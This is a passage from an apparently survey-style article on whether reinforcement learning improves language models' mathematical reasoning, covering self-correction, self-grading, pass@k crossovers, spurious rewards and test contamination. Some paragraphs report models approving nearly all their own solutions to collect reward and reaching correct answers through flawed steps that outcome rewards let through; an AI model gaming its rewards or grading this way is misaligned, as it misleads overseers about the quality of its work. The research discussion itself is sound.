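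These runs were short, though, and their effects were small. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 31% to 35%, and the prompt limited its responses to 750 tokens. R1-Zero wrote far longer responses and trained for thousands of steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about runs on that scale.

When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the smallest model again with a line telling it to reconsider, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the instruction. Still, the result resembles the restart experiment, in which changing the instructions brought out a behavior that training had left unused.

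Models that have had far more reasoning training also seldom correct themselves. In the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. During RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw reflection turn a right answer into a wrong one, which the team calls an "Oops moment". In one response, the model reached the right answer, 11, then re-examined the problem and ended with 17.

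Models trained on reflections do better even if those reflections rarely correct anything. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions cut off at different points, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on solutions that continued to a sixth candidate answer gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on ones that stopped at the first. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers. Seeing a problem worked several ways seems to have made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at catching mistakes.

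### Can the model tell when it is wrong?

Checking is useful only if the model can recognise a bad solution. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, tested this separately by having models grade their own finished solutions. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, reused those results and added their own method. The figures below are averages over five mathematics tests. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, then the percentage of the model's own solutions that it graded correctly.

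| Qwen2.5 version | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 15.5 / 34.8 | 29.8 / 40.9 | 41.2 / 49.2 |
| Base model after direct RL | 24.0 / 26.8 | 32.5 / 35.8 | 41.7 / 46.6 |
| Base model after FABSVer | 26.6 / 79.8 | 33.9 / 77.0 | 44.1 / 73.7 |

A model that approved every solution would grade correctly as often as it solved problems. After direct RL, all three models' grading accuracy was within 5 points of their solve rate. They solved many more problems than the base models, but they approved nearly everything they wrote. The instruction-tuned models graded slightly better even though they solved fewer problems. None of the RL runs started from the instruction-tuned models, so the table doesn't show whether direct RL would have made them worse at grading.

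Some evidence of that comes from another model, Qwen3-8B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied GRPO to it with its thinking mode off. The model's average confidence in its answers on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident when it was wrong. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning, so this isn't a clean test of an ordinary instruction-tuned model either.

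FABSVer makes models grade their own solutions in the same response. A correct answer with a correct grade earns a reward of 1, a correct answer with a wrong grade earns 0.5, and a wrong answer graded as wrong earns 0.25. Early in training, the models graded almost every answer as correct, which earned more reward as their answers improved. They started learning to spot their own mistakes only when their accuracy levelled off.

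The improvement is real but smaller than the table suggests. When a model gets most problems wrong, it can score well by rejecting everything. The 1.5-billion-parameter model would have graded 73.4% of its solutions correctly that way, so its 79.8% is a gain of only about 6 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same comparison gives a gain of about 18 points. (Pan and colleagues also gave the two smaller models a brief cold start on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, because they had trouble with the format.)

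### Right answers from wrong steps

An answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. Yu and colleagues give an example from their MATH run, the one in which both their measures improved. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with two corners outside the region and calculated its area as half of 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5. A second model that followed these steps would also get the right answer.

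In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tried to measure how common such solutions are. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, on the GSM8K word problems. It involved no RL. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and Zhang fine-tuned it on the ones that passed a filter. Filtering by the final answer alone resembles outcome-based RL because both let flawed reasoning through whenever the answer is right.

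A program then recalculated the arithmetic in the solutions, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. About 34% of the solutions with correct answers failed these checks. In Zhang's illustrative example, a solution contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45, which therefore didn't come from that line.

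When Zhang kept every solution with a correct answer, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.6% by the third of five rounds and then slipped to 85.8%, while the share of solutions that passed the checks stayed flat or fell slightly. When Zhang kept only solutions that passed the checks, that share rose and accuracy reached 91.0%.

The 34% may include solutions whose errors didn't affect the answer, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of what Zhang calls lucky guesses. A model may write a wrong sum in its reasoning and then correct it, and the program would still count the error. An audit of 100 rejected solutions found that only around 3% were wrongly rejected, but it doesn't show how many of the errors affected the answer.

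The checks can also be too lenient. A solution passes the arithmetic check automatically if it contains no arithmetic that the program can read, and about a fifth of the correct solutions passed this way after five rounds of answer-only filtering. The method therefore suits word problems, where the steps are mostly arithmetic. It would be of little use on the Sudoku and futoshiki traces, which contained no steps to check.

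## Does RL add reasoning ability or make existing ability easier to draw out?

A model that solves more problems after RL may have learned something new, or it may now solve on its first attempt problems that used to take it many attempts. To tell these apart, researchers have the pre-RL model attempt each problem many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

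Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL helps with one and hurts the other:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 5% | 80% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@64 | about 84% | 50% |

For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Before RL, the model therefore has a 96% chance of solving A within 64 attempts and a 73% chance of solving B. After RL, it will almost certainly solve A, but no number of attempts will solve B. The trained model is much better with a single attempt, but the original has a higher average pass@k on the two problems from 21 attempts onwards.

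Because p is unknown in practice, researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If one of four sampled responses is correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### The original model catches up

The case that RL only draws out existing ability rests largely on one set of experiments. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL, using 128 attempts per problem on most mathematics tests and 1,024 on the smallest. The RL runs on mathematics all started from base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

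The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

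Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and tested it as training went on:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. So the narrowing looks more like an effect of long training than an immediate effect of RL.

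*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why pass@256 can fall during RL. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts probably has a success rate of around 12.5%, which makes it practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

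They also tracked individual problems. During ordinary RL, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. A falling average can therefore hide real gains. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of the newly solved problems may reflect luck, though, since a model with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

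### How solid are the crossovers?

Pass@k curves look more certain than they are because estimates at neighbouring values of k, such as 64 and 65, reuse the same responses, so a chance difference at one value carries over to the next. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counted a crossover as real only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one, judged by an error band that covered the whole curve.

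Few published crossovers pass that test. Yang re-examined nine public checkpoints, including the four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, which were trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama base models. The curves crossed visibly for all four, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test. It passed narrowly, and failed once Yang corrected for the number of models tested. The other crossovers may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

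Whether the curves cross can also depend on the limit on response length. DeepScaleR-1.5B started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The two models' curves crossed with a limit of 32,000 tokens but not with 8,000, where the starting model reached the limit on 31% of its responses and DeepScaleR on 12%.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed real crossovers, but the evidence did not support a loss in two 7-billion-parameter models. All four had started from reasoning-tuned models.

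The small models' losses came from very few problems. Within 128 attempts, DeepScaleR failed 33 problems that its starting model had solved and solved about 12 that the starting model hadn't. ProRL-1.5B, trained from the same starting model, behaved much like the two-problem example. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never.

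On the problems they had lost the ability to solve, both models mostly repeated one wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, it still succeeded only 17% of the time. RL had improved performance on most hard problems but made mistakes on a few of them very hard to correct.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Pass@k counts any correct answer, however the model reached it. On AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

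Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RL. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

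The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead on that metric was small on MATH-500 and the AMC23 competition set, and absent on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rewarding correct answers can favour sound reasoning, just as it can make useful checks more common. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, GRPO on average gives sound attempts a positive advantage and flawed ones a negative advantage.

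But this argument assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time. It describes how RL could make sound reasoning more frequent, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but doesn't show that RL creates it. Individual attempts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning also still get a positive advantage. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model was solving most of the easier training questions almost every time, but many of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

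The size of the gap is in some doubt because the judge graded reasoning on completeness as well as accuracy, so a base model that skipped steps in a valid solution could lose credit. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found less guessing. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each 7-billion-parameter model had solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that guessing explains only part of the base model's recovery.

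### When demonstrations broaden the model and RL narrows it

Supervised training can have the opposite effect on pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. Yang made a more controlled comparison, starting five runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also a base model, and testing them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. GRPO with groups of eight raised single-attempt accuracy by 23 points, against 12 for SFT on reference solutions. Yet all four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it, while the SFT run ended 24 ahead. (Of the GRPO runs, only the one with groups of eight met Yang's criterion for a real crossover.)

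Bansal and colleagues found that RL's effect depends on the training that precedes it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then applied direct RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL to the same checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve.

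The ranking depended on how many correct solutions SFT could use for each problem. From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the results on GSM8K were:

| Solutions per problem for SFT | Best on one attempt | Best over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Direct RL and SFT followed by RL, about equal | All three about equal |
| About 23 | SFT followed by RL | SFT alone |

Direct RL did as well as the full pipeline, without using any worked solutions, when the SFT data had one solution per problem. When the data had many solutions per problem, SFT exposed the model to a range of methods that RL had not found by itself.

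Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined those solutions rather than producing new ones. They conclude that direct RL expands what a model can do, but 32 attempts are too few to establish that. Yang's GRPO runs were also ahead at 32 attempts and fell behind only at around 200.

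Direct RL also did worse than SFT on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion mathematics-heavy tokens to pretraining closed the gap, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original data gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. RL seems to build on skills learned in pretraining, at least at this scale.

All of these checkpoints were base models. An instruction-tuned model was already trained with SFT, but usually on a broad mix of requests rather than on solutions to the problems used in RL. It therefore falls somewhere between Bansal and colleagues' two cases.

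### Scores that rise without better reasoning

RL sometimes raises scores even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for responses that matched a wrong answer, and 21.4 points with random rewards.

Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, but they can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Before RL, about 65% of this model's responses included Python code that it wrote as part of its reasoning but did not run, and those responses were more accurate than the rest. After RL, even with spurious rewards, over 90% of its responses included such code. Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which on average favours responses that were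 already likely. The same spurious rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases. It couldn't do this with problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. A Qwen model's large gain on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence of new reasoning ability, unless the researchers also show that random rewards don't produce a similar gain.

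Some of the gains from RL come from the model learning to end its responses. In Yang's tests, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B exceeded an 8,000-token limit on 78% of its responses. A version trained by RL did so on 3%, and its single-attempt accuracy was 42 points higher. An instruction-tuned model usually already ends its responses, so it has less to gain this way.

Some gains remain under cleaner conditions. The advantage that Wen and colleagues measured was especially clear on AIME 2025, which came out after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended. In Yang's tests on the 1,060 competition problems, all four RL-trained models improved their single-attempt accuracy by 4 to 11 points, although some of those problems may have been in the original pretraining data. Outside the Qwen family, Bansal and colleagues' model improved with correct rewards. These results are evidence that RL improves single-attempt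 accuracy, but much weaker evidence on whether it lets a model solve problems it could never solve before.

### What happens with instruction-tuned models?

Only a few of these experiments started from instruction-tuned models, and their results differ.

Yue and colleagues tested a programming model that other researchers had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. On three sets of programming problems, the starting model again caught up after enough attempts. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics results in one respect, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck. Among the LiveCodeBench problems they list individually, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four problems that the starting model solved and solved one that it failed, but five problems are too few to show a reliable difference. Yue and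 colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, measured GSM8K accuracy at 13 public checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, saved every 200 steps during RL. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they measured it on only 128 problems, so the gain is three problems.

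They then inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and recorded the model's internal activations as it processed them. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish corrupted solutions from clean ones using only these activations. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random corrupted solution above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

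For the added-3 mistake, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no larger than the measurement error. Scores for the other two types of mistake were similarly flat. The same method could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but hardly at all at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's choice of output but did not change its internal representation of reasoning errors.

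That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. A probe can show that a model contains information about an error, but not that the model uses it, so RL could have taught the model to act on the same information more often. In some layers, the probe already scored above 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the study did not measure any earlier changes. Results from a small model that gained 3 points on school arithmetic may not apply to one that gains 40 points on competition problems or learns to use tools.

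The best evidence that RL can add an ability to an instruction-tuned model comes from puzzles in a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the language from an old computer game, Manufactoria. A program reads a robot's strip of coloured tape, removing colours from the front or adding them to the end, and must accept only strips with a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

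Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected when groups rarely contain both passing and failing programs. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. This gave it a learning signal, although complete solutions stayed below 1%. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

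This might still count as amplification. If the 128 attempts covered all 100 test puzzles, 12,800 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. RL sampled 768 attempts at every step, so it could have found rarer solutions than the test did. But ordinary GRPO sampled just as many and still stalled, so partial credit must have changed the model enough for it to start finding solutions. With any realistic number of attempts, the result is a new ability.

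*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents the strongest version of the opposing view, arguing that without outside exploration, ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model already contains. The result of the puzzle experiment is hard to reconcile with that claim. The experiment used no demonstrations, but its reward contained more information than pass or fail, which may be why it got further.

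A synthesis in Hu and colleagues' survey may explain both results. In controlled tasks, RL extended what models could do when earlier SFT had taught them the basic component skills, but generalized poorly when SFT had shown them complete solutions. A second experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* is consistent with this. It used RL to train the same Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem involved one complication, such as a rotating or moving box. After this training, the model solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined two complications, which it had almost never solved before.

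The model's success rate remained near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever. When the model was trained with partial credit on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests it passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and it never wrote a complete solution.
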